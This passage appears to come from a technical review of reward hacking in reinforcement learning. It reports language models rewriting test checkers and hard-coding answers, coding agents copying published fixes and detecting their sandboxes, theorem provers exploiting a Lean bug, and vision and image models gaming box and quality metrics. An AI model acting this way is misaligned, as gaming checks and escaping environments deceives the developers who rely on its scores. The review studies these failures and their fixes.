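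For two small Qwen models, the share of cheating examples also affected the final rate of cheating. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples showed cheating, and both models ended between 45% and 52% at higher shares. Oddly, Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% with no fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that the honest examples, which still made up most of the data, taught it to solve more puzzles, so it had less to gain from cheating.

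The fine-tuning data may also have influenced the choice of exploit. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always rewrote the checking function, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target and never the test file. The models also differ in size, so this comparison can't show whether the data caused the difference.

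### Do the habits carry over?

Khalifa and colleagues next gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model, GPT-5 nano, flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed value chosen to pass them. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

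Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 4% before any training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning but rose to 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise site, the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

The models had mostly learned to override the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers. One model, asked for the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly, returned 1 and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that models pick up a general disposition to exploit the reward, and the change of method supports that.

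But this transfer did not require much generalization, because the HumanEval prompt had nearly the same form as the training prompt. It asked for edited versions of a solution file and a test file, and told the model that only passing the test would earn a reward. The percentages also leave out solutions that fail the visible tests, so they would rise if a model cheated as often as before but solved fewer problems honestly.

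### When models don't find the loophole

Models don't quickly make a habit of exploiting every loophole. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes how hard it was to produce reward hacking on purpose. The group built a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the solution really works. The easiest exploit is to include a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the verifier computes the expected output from the same input data that it gives the model's program, so the program can swap the data for a case with a known answer. Every problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

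EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on these problems, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the model feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that overstates the hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier's tests missed.

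EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned so slowly in reinforcement learning because it rarely used exploits unasked. The group had not yet reported results from the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS, which would test this idea.

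Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that turns up among the rollouts, and the Countdown-Code results fit this well. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that EleutherAI struggled to corrupt, did not learn to cheat on the puzzles from reinforcement learning alone, but it cheated heavily once its fine-tuning data contained a few hacks. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran experiments with hidden rewards for certain keywords, also reports that the frequency of a hack before training often predicts whether it will emerge.

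How often an exploit turns up in training also depends on the number of rollouts. At the 512 rollouts per step that DeepSeek used, an exploit that occurs once in 100 attempts appears about five times in every step. One that occurs once in 10,000 attempts appears about once in 20 steps, and the updates in between may make it rarer. Over thousands of steps, though, even a rare exploit has many chances to appear. EleutherAI's failure covers only the training runs its budget allowed, so it is good evidence that models don't always find a loophole quickly, but much weaker evidence that they would never find it.

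IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits arose spontaneously in nearly every setting it tested. In some settings, such as those in which a model graded itself, the model found the exploit by chance and training amplified it. In others, such as those with a flawed metric, the reward favoured cheating from the start. A model that grades itself can easily discover that high grades are rewarded, whereas most of EleutherAI's exploits required the model to notice a specific flaw and write code for it. These results are compatible with EleutherAI's if the main difference is how easily a model stumbles on the exploit.

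### Looking up the answer

Models trained on real software repairs can also pass tests by copying the developers' own fix. The tasks often come from public projects, so that fix may be online or in the project's version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools) repeatedly obtained the published fix and built their patch from it. Unlike a lookup table, the patch may be good. But copying a fix doesn't teach the model to work out a repair from the bug report and the code, which is what the training was meant to reward.

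Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a model the company released in October 2026. During one stage of training, the model searched for final answers in projects' version histories and on GitHub, PyPI and Hugging Face, which host code or models. The company was more surprised that the model also detected that it was running in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code. Liquid AI tightened its sandboxes in response and says that its published scores come from sealed environments. It gives no figures for how often the searches happened or how much reward they earned.

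The company says the behaviour looks emergent but might come from similar patterns in the training data. Countdown-Code makes that explanation plausible, since fewer than 200 examples were enough to start a habit that reinforcement learning then amplified. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) instead attributes such searches to earlier reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answer. In Gui's tests, nearly every leading coding model searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems, even though the environment had been sealed. Both explanations could be true, and tests on finished models can't show which stage of training produced the habit.

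### Proof checkers

The strictest rule in common use is a formal proof checker. In a language such as Lean, a mathematical proof is written as code, and a program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The check covers every case of the theorem, so there are no sample inputs to memorise. The main remaining targets for exploitation are the software around the logical core and, if the model can alter it, the statement of the theorem.

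DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in 2025, got credit for several proofs because of a bug in Lean. The command `apply?` searches Lean's library for results that might help with the current step, and is meant for people who are still writing a proof. *LeanTree* (2025) explains that a finished proof must not contain `apply?` because it means the same as `sorry`, Lean's keyword for an unfilled gap. The bug let some proofs that contained `apply?` compile as if they were complete.

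*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines one such proof, written by the 7-billion-parameter version of the prover for a Putnam competition problem. It looks like an ordinary proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds for a first case and that each case implies the next. For the second part, the code tries a series of standard methods and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. The rest of the proof just passes the supposed result along. The audit used Lean to list the axioms the proof relied on, and also found that the proof would not compile without the `apply?` fallback.

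*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found the flaw in at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *LeanTree* names two invalid Putnam proofs and suggests that the 7-billion-parameter version may have beaten the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems about cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets) because only the smaller model learned to exploit the flaw with `apply?`. That is plausible, but a handful of invalid proofs can't show that training made the command more common.

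A model could also alter the theorem and prove something easier. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) guards against this in its evaluation by running each proof through Lean and checking that the theorem is still the one the model was asked to prove.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* concludes that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". EleutherAI's results show that this claim is too broad for coding models. But `apply?` is a standard command that a model is likely to try when stuck, so the prover probably first earned a reward with it early in training.

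Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0, and *LeanTree* bans the command by default. The Lean community has also released a stricter checker, comparator, which accepts only a conservative set of axioms and rejects commands that might be unsafe, such as `native_decide`, which settles a step by running compiled code. A proof that uses `native_decide` depends on Lean's whole compiler being correct, and known compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of false statements.

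## How do vision models game box and image metrics?

Developers usually reward a vision model with a metric that researchers already use to compare finished models, such as mAP for object detection. Researchers normally compute such a metric over a whole test set and read it alongside other metrics. During training, it scores one output at a time and is often the only metric used.

### A box for everything on the list

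In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, to detect objects. The model is given a photograph and a list of names or descriptions, and must draw a labelled box around each listed object that appears in the photograph. The researchers added one to three descriptions from other images to each training prompt, so some listed objects aren't there.

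They first tried two standard rewards, AP50 (average precision at an IoU of 0.5) and mAP. Both used the official scoring code for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled boxes in 80 categories. This code skips any category that has no labelled box in the images it is scoring. That hardly matters on a whole test set, because every category appears somewhere, so a box around a nonexistent bicycle counts as a false positive. But when the code scores a single photograph without a bicycle, it ignores any bicycle boxes the model predicts.

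Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the list asks for a dog, a cat, a bicycle and an umbrella. Rollout A draws perfect boxes around the two animals only. Rollout B draws the same boxes plus one each for a bicycle and an umbrella. The code scores only dogs and cats, so both rollouts get an mAP of 1. If the photograph also showed an umbrella, A's score would drop to 0.67, while B might still get 1. So when a model isn't sure whether an object is present, drawing a box for it never lowers the score and sometimes raises it.

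The model learned to draw boxes for everything on the list. Its responses became much longer, especially with the AP50 reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. It also drew the same box several times, and these outputs still earned a relatively high mAP reward. False positives that rank below the correct boxes, like the box around the bush in the earlier example, barely lower average precision. This likely explains the repeated boxes around objects that were in the image, which the skipped categories can't account for.

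Shen and colleagues then tested the models on COCO photographs, leaving out categories with more than ten boxes because vision-language models tend to miss objects when there are many. The prompt listed all 80 categories. They also used OVDEval, a harder detection test that includes misleading descriptions of objects not in the picture. The table gives precision and recall at an IoU of 0.5.

| Reward | mAP on COCO | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | OVDEval |
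|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| mAP with a penalty on surplus boxes | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Training with mAP as the reward lowered mAP. Recall also fell slightly, so the extra boxes didn't find more objects. The mAP reward uses stricter overlap thresholds than AP50 but did hardly any better, because it still doesn't count boxes in categories that the code skips.

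The long, repetitive outputs, which disappeared when the reward changed, are better evidence of reward hacking than the lower mAP. A lower score alone doesn't prove hacking, since mAP also fell below its starting point, to 12.6, when the researchers trained on COCO's own photographs instead of a dataset with richer descriptions.

### The penalty on surplus boxes

The new reward, called odLength, multiplies mAP by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

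$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{L_{gt}}{L_{pred}}\right) \times \text{mAP}$$

Here L_gt is the number of correct boxes and L_pred is the number the model drew. In the example, rollout A still gets 1, but rollout B, which has four boxes for two animals, gets 0.5. The factor can't exceed 1, so drawing too few boxes doesn't increase the reward.

With this reward, mAP rose to 21.1, compared with 18.5 for a model trained to imitate correct answers. The model also began to identify which listed objects were present before drawing any boxes. That step had no benefit under the old reward, which did not penalize boxes for absent objects.

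The penalty makes doubtful boxes risky. A model that has found four objects and draws a fifth box by mistake loses a fifth of its reward, so it may leave out an object it isn't sure about. Shen and colleagues warn that this can slightly reduce recall. But their own tables show recall going up in all three sizes of model they trained:

| Model size | Precision before and after (%) | Recall before and after (%) |
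|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 56.06 → 67.34 | 33.79 → 43.84 |
| 7 billion | 54.73 → 74.46 | 33.36 → 41.2 |
| 32 billion | 57.26 → 74.04 | 47.58 → 48.67 |

Recall improved less than precision, and in the largest model it barely changed. If the penalty has a downside, it is that recall might have improved more without it. It's hard to say how much more, because the model gamed the reward in the runs without the penalty that could serve as a comparison.

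The penalty also allows some guessing. It compares only the number of boxes, so a model that has found two of four objects can add two guesses without lowering the factor.

### A bad first try

Some rewards are given for progress instead of a result. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. Models that are good at finding whole objects often draw a box around the entire mug instead. The new model first locates the mug, then draws a box around the handle, then evaluates that box and either keeps it or draws a better one.

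To encourage useful corrections, the researchers added a reward for improvement. Its simplest form is the difference between the two boxes:

$$R_{improve} = \max(0,\; \text{IoU}_{final} - \text{IoU}_{first})$$

They trained one version of the model with this form as a test. The first box's IoU improved for a while, then collapsed towards zero. The model had learned to start with a bad box so that an ordinary second box would look like a big improvement. This result comes from a single run, but the training curves show the first box's collapse clearly.

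Mehrab and colleagues also reward the first box's own accuracy, but with the weights they use, a bad first box still doesn't lower the total reward. Say the final box has an IoU of 0.75. A first box with an IoU of 0.7 earns 0.7 for its own accuracy and 0.05 for the improvement, for a total of 0.75. A first box that misses the handle completely earns nothing for its own accuracy and 0.75 for the improvement, for the same total. The actual rewards are all twice as large, but the comparison is the same.

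The solution was to compare the final box with an outside standard as well. Before training, the researchers ran SAM3, a strong model that outlines objects from short phrases, on every training question and stored its scores. The improvement reward then became

$$R_{improve} = \max\big(0,\; \text{IoU}_{final} - \max(\text{IoU}_{first}, \text{IoU}_{SAM3})\big)$$

If SAM3 has an IoU of 0.6 on the handle, the good first box still leads to a total of 0.75, but the bad one now gets only 0.15, all of it for the improvement. With this baseline, the first box no longer collapsed. The baseline doesn't help on questions where SAM3 finds nothing, because its score is then 0 and the formula goes back to the simple version.

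The corrected reward improved the first box. Late in training, the first and final boxes were about equally good, and the model usually left the first box unchanged. On InstructPart, a test of finding parts, the full method averaged 75.56% IoU, compared with 73.98% for a version trained without the self-correction step. The trained model still got 75.40% when prompted to answer straight away, so nearly all the benefit came from training on corrections rather than making them when answering.

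Mehrab and colleagues closed another loophole in advance. One of their rewards requires the part's box to lie inside the object's box. A model could satisfy this by drawing the same box twice, so the reward also requires the part's box to be different and smaller. It still accepts a box inside any object of the right kind, so a model can earn it by boxing the handle of the wrong mug.

### Boxes that shrink and boxes that grow

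When a task calls for only one box, a model can't pad its answer with extra ones. Shen and colleagues also trained their model to find a single object from a description, using IoU as the reward, and its accuracy on a difficult outside test rose from 56.51% to 63.14%. But even with a single box, a rule may check only its size or only its centre.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G1*, found this in models that locate buttons and icons in screenshots, a skill AI agents need to use a computer. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model separately with two common rewards, using 900 examples from phone apps, websites and desktop programs. The hit reward is 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the correct box, and 0 otherwise. The overlap reward is the IoU of the two boxes.

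With the hit reward, the model's clicks became more accurate, but its boxes shrank and their IoU fell later in training. With the overlap reward, the boxes grew and their IoU rose, but fewer of their centres landed on the target. Zhou and colleagues show these trends as curves and arrows, without numbers.

The hit reward ignores box size, so a tiny box can earn as much as a correct one. According to the paper, boxes shrink because small ones concentrate on the core of the target, which makes their centres more likely to land on it.

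The growth is easier to see with numbers. Say a button is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 24 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 16 × 20 = 320 square pixels and cover 1,280 together, so the IoU is 0.25. If the model keeps the centre where it is and widens the box to 88 pixels, the box covers the whole button. The shared area is now 800 square pixels out of 1,760, and the IoU rises to 0.45. The centre is still 4 pixels outside the button, so a click there would miss. When a model isn't sure where a button is, a wide box is a good way to get some overlap. (Oversized boxes can pass a loose overlap threshold in the same way.)

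Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking, but they aren't equally harmful. If an agent only clicks the centre of the box, it doesn't matter that the box is too small. The overlap reward is a bigger problem for such an agent because it makes the clicks less accurate.

Their solution was to combine the two rewards and add a third for the position of the edges:

$$R = R_{Hit} + 0.25\,R_{IoU} + 0.125\,R_{Box}, \qquad R_{Box} = \frac{4}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{1}{1-e_i}}$$

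Here e_i is the error in one edge of the box, as a share of the image's width or height. R_Box is 1 for a perfect box and falls as the edges move further from their correct positions. Adding R_Box improved accuracy and IoU, and brought the boxes closer to the right size.

R_Box can't replace the other two rewards, though. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, the misplaced box in the example would still score 0.99, because 24 pixels is a tiny share of the width. When the researchers trained on R_Box alone, the model didn't even produce answers in the right format. They suspect this happened because bad boxes also earned a reward.

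The final model, GUI-G1-3B, located 90.3% of targets on ScreenSpot, a standard test, and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software. InfiGUI-R1-3B, an earlier model that combined the hit and overlap rewards without R_Box, scored 87.5% and 35.7%. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from R_Box, because GUI-G1-3B also used different training data, skipped the written reasoning and changed how GRPO weights its examples.

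Many later systems avoid the problem by predicting a point to click instead of a box. The usual reward is 1 if the point is inside the correct box. Because this gives a click on the edge of a button as much reward as one in the middle, *UI-AGILE* (2025) uses a reward that falls with distance from the centre. But *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) found that more detailed rewards performed about as well as the simple one, and kept the simple one. *GUI-C$^2$* (2026) has the model give both a point and a box. It rewards the point for hitting the target and the box for overlapping it, so the model can change the size of its box without moving its click.

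### Errors that nobody exploited

A rule that rewards clicks inside a drawn box can be wrong without leading to reward hacking. The area that responds to a click doesn't always match the box someone drew around the button, so the rule can reject clicks that work. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) tested whether this matters in training by comparing the box reward with a reward based on what the click did. It used 1,745 training examples from Gitea, a web application for hosting code, and three random seeds. The errors in the box reward acted like random noise and averaged out.

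This only works if the rule is right often enough. *GUI-G$^2$* (2025) trained a similar model with random rewards, and its performance got steadily worse.

*Right Click, Wrong Box* also gives a reason to be careful with small differences between models. On ScreenSpot-v2, a revised version of the standard test, it found effects of about 1.4 points that reversed when the researchers repeated training with another seed. GUI-G1-3B's lead over InfiGUI-R1-3B is also 1.4 points, and although it was measured on a different test, ScreenSpot-Pro, it could easily be luck.

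### The right text in a worse picture

Developers also use rules to train image generators, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted GRPO to these models and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two kinds of rule. For a prompt like "a photo of four giraffes", an object detector counts the giraffes, and the reward is

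$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{gen} - N_{ref}|}{N_{ref}}$$

Here N_gen is the number of objects in the picture and N_ref is the number in the prompt. Three giraffes instead of four would earn 0.75. Similar rules check colours and positions. For a prompt that asks for a sign with certain words on it, a program reads the text in the picture, and the reward is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{ref}},\, 0\right)$$

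This time N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text, and N_e is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the text in the picture. A sign reading "OPEM" instead of "OPEN" earns 0.75. Both formulas are fixed, but they depend on learned models to find the objects and read the letters, and neither measures whether the picture looks good.

The researchers trained the model with and without a KL penalty, which discourages it from drifting from the original model. They then measured quality on separate prompts with learned models that were not part of the reward. Of these models, DeQA rates image quality and ImageReward predicts which pictures people prefer.

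| Training | Score on the rule | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects: no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects: with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text: before training | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Text: no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text: with KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

Without the KL penalty, the models did what the rules asked, but their pictures got worse. With it, they scored about as well on the rules and lost almost no image quality. They also learned a real skill, since training with the penalty on prompts for two to four objects raised the model's score on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. Unlike a language model that answers a question with the word "config", the image model got better at the task in the prompt, but without the penalty it lost image quality, which the reward didn't measure.

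The penalty slows training, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) left it out of most experiments because of the slowdown, but kept it for the object rules, where performance was worse without it.

### Why the image models drifted so far

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, repeated this kind of training without the KL penalty. As training on the text rule continued, the letters filled more of the picture until almost nothing else was left. The text score rose from 0.58 to 0.94, but the score on the object rules fell from 0.63 to 0.52. An average of three quality measures, scaled so that the original model scores 1.00, fell to 0.88.

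Part of the problem was a safeguard that had stopped working. GRPO compares the probability of an output under the new policy with its probability under the old one. If a rewarded output has already become more probable by a set amount, the update ignores it, which keeps any one step from going too far. For one step of image generation, the logarithm of this ratio is

$$\log r = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2\,\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

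Here Δμ is the change in the policy's prediction for that step, σ is the noise level, Δt is the step size and ε is random noise. The second term averages to zero and the first is never positive, so the ratio tends to be below 1 and rewarded outputs rarely reach the upper limit. None reached it in the runs that *GRPO-Guard* examined.

The method removes the first term and rescales the second, so the same limit works for every step. It also balances how much each step contributes to the update. With the text rule, average quality recovered from 0.88 to 0.99, and the text score stayed at 0.93. With the object rules, quality recovered only from 0.84 to 0.89. The faulty safeguard therefore caused most of the quality loss with the text rule, but a smaller part of it with the object rules. According to the paper, the method can't remove reward hacking that comes from the reward itself.

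The quality measures also have gaps. Training on PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, raised the quality average to 1.16, but the image generator drew nearly the same face every time, with distorted body proportions. The quality measures rate each picture separately, so they can't detect that all the pictures look alike.

### What the rules left out

Each of these rules left out one quantity. The detection reward did not count boxes for absent objects, and the improvement reward did not measure how good the first box was. The hit reward did not depend on the size of the box, the overlap reward did not depend on where the box's centre was, and the image rules did not measure how the picture looked.

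For boxes, the researchers could measure what was missing and add it to the reward. Stricter overlap thresholds, like those in Vision-R1, only raise the standard for what the rule already measures, so they wouldn't have made the COCO code count boxes for absent objects. Nobody has a formula for a good picture, so the researchers working on images limited how far the model could move from its starting point. This can protect qualities no one has thought to measure, but it also slows the learning the reward was meant to produce.

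## Which errors in a rule get exploited?

Nearly every rule-based reward has errors, but policies learn to exploit only some of them. Theory shows only that a policy could exploit almost any imperfect rule. Recent experiments found that the most harmful errors consistently reward a kind of bad output that the policy already produces occasionally.

### A theorem about safe proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

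They prove that this kind of safety is almost impossible. Suppose the set of possible policies contains an open set, which roughly means that one can change some policy's probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Then the proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

This happens because a policy's expected reward is an average over its outputs, weighted by how often it produces each one. Suppose the prime-factor task from earlier has three possible outputs. A real solution has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, a lookup table has 1 and 0, and a program that crashes has 0 and 0. A policy that solves the problem half the time and crashes otherwise scores 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that writes the lookup table 60% of the time and crashes otherwise scores 0.6 on the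 proxy reward and 0 on the true reward, so it is better by the proxy and worse by the true reward. A similar example can be built whenever the proxy gives two outputs the same reward and the true reward does not. Replacing the better output with the worse one lowers the true reward but leaves the proxy reward unchanged, and a small gain elsewhere then raises the proxy reward.

Ruling out bad policies doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for policies whose proxy reward is close to the best possible, and for policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

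If the only options in the example are to write the real solution every time, the lookup table every time or the crashing program every time, however, the two rewards never rank two options in opposite orders. Each only gives equal scores to some pair that the other ranks. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is a proxy that is informative, different from the true reward and unhackable. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, which rules out sets where the policies' behaviour varies along only one line.) But "unhackable" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the proxy in the example still rewards the lookup table as much as the real solution.

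Language models give every possible next token some probability, rather than choosing from a short list of fixed behaviours, and training shifts those probabilities gradually. A neural network can't produce every combination of probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but there is no reason to expect the network's limits to rule out the policies a designer needs ruled out. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict the policies or limit the optimisation. They also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies on which the rewards disagree.

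Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early attempt to measure when flawed rewards get exploited. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations, including road traffic and insulin dosing, and trained networks of very different sizes. Five of the nine led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. One traffic reward was based on average speed instead of commute time. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. These networks were tiny by today's standards, but the result shows why a rule that works with a weak model can fail with a stronger one.

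### An experiment with a known true reward

In most studies of reward hacking, researchers can't compute the true reward of each rollout, so they rely on separate tests or judges. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a task in which a program can compute this reward exactly.

The task is to explain decisions by authorization policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an action, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. The paper calls these policies gates, which avoids confusion with the policy being trained. A gate's decision depends on ten features of the request, such as the tool, the target domain, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

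The model gets the request, the gate's rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences on why the gate decided as it did. A good explanation cites the features that mattered and no others. A set of features is a *sufficient reason* if fixing them guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if dropping any feature breaks that guarantee. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal reason that the text cites, counting whichever reason it covers best. The true reward combines them as

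$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong statement of the decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of flawed verifier, each wrong in one known way:

- The outcome-only verifier checks whether the text states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency proxy scores how far the cited features guarantee the decision.
- The recall-only verifier leaves out precision.
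- The noisy verifier misreads at random whether the text cites each feature.
- The coarse verifier can't tell similar features apart.
- The outdated verifier uses a gate with one rule missing.
- The last verifier uses a language model to identify the cited features.

Each run started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and lasted 150 steps, with eight rollouts per step. The flawed verifier alone determined the updates, but the exact one also scored every rollout. Final scores come from 96 explanations of decisions by gates that were not in the training set. The model scored 0.731 before training. Two runs with the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905, a mean of 0.871.

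With the sufficiency proxy, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, it ended at 0.639. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one late rollout, it explained a blocked email by citing eight features, of which three mattered. Precision was 3/8, or 0.375, and recall was 1, so the true reward was 2 × 0.375 × 1/1.375, or 0.55. The proxy reward was 1, because three features that guarantee a decision still guarantee it when five more are added, so the rule did not penalize the padding.

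The explanations got slightly shorter as they filled up with irrelevant features, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier has the same flaw and produced a similar result, with a proxy reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

The outcome-only verifier failed in another way, by saturating. Almost every rollout stated the right decision and received full reward. The model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps because all eight rollouts had the same reward. The true reward ended at 0.714, too close to the starting score to count as a clear loss, but the run also missed the gain that the exact reward produced. This case is extreme because the model only had to repeat a decision already in the prompt. A rule that checks the answer to a hard maths problem takes much longer to saturate.

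### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each verifier without training a model. They had it score artificial explanations whose true reward they knew, such as faithful ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with every feature. They used the scores to compute *selection error*, the probability that the worse of two explanations with different true rewards gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half an error. They also checked whether the verifier's error was *optimistic*, meaning that it scores explanations above their true reward on average, or *pessimistic*, meaning that it scores them below.

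Selection error matters because GRPO compares rollouts with one another. A verifier can score every explanation 0.3 too low without changing the advantages, but if it ranks a worse explanation above a better one, it trains the model to favor the worse one.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
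| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Outdated gate | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The verifiers with a selection error below 0.1 did little harm, even when their scores were far off. Late in training, the outdated gate underestimated the true reward by more than 0.3, but the models trained on it still did about as well as those trained on the exact reward.

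To summarise the results, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

Here damage is the true reward lost compared with exact training, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps in which the rollouts' rewards differed. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking did more than twice as much damage when the verifier was optimistic.

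That comparison depends on the factor u, though. The sufficiency proxy and the 15% noise had similar selection errors and did about the same total damage, 0.218 and 0.208 on average. The sufficiency proxy did its damage in fewer steps because its rewards were often all equal. The clear difference was in the model's behaviour. With the noisy verifier, the model had nothing to exploit, and its explanations became muddled instead of padded.

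### What replicated

The researchers repeated the experiment in different training software, with two models and several training set-ups. In all ten repeat runs with the sufficiency proxy, the model cited more features and ended with a lower true reward than its counterpart trained on the exact reward. In seven of them, the gap in reward exceeded two standard errors. The recall-only verifier again led to padding, and the outcome-only verifier again saturated.

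The size of the loss didn't replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. The formula's constants also changed, so it can't predict how large a loss a given error will cause.

The repeat runs support the distinction between optimistic and pessimistic errors. In a set-up with the same number of trained parameters as the original, 15% noise lowered the true reward by only 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs, while the sufficiency proxy lowered it by 0.083 and 0.093. The damage from noise depends heavily on the training method. In an early version of the original experiment, which had no limit on the size of each update, the same noise reduced the true reward to 0.083.

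A more capable starting model can also be easier to corrupt. With Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency proxy did no clear damage at first, but after longer fine-tuning on good explanations, the same proxy lowered performance by 0.087. Doubling the amount of reinforcement learning without the longer fine-tuning had no such effect.

It is less certain that the results carry over to real gates. The researchers converted 14 public authorization policies to the same format, but the models learned very little from training on them because the task was too easy. The researchers also tested the padding model from the main experiment on five of these policies. It still cited nearly everything but had the highest average F1 of the six models tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. On those policies, the padding did not show up even in scores from the formula used as the true reward.

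### Random errors and repeated errors

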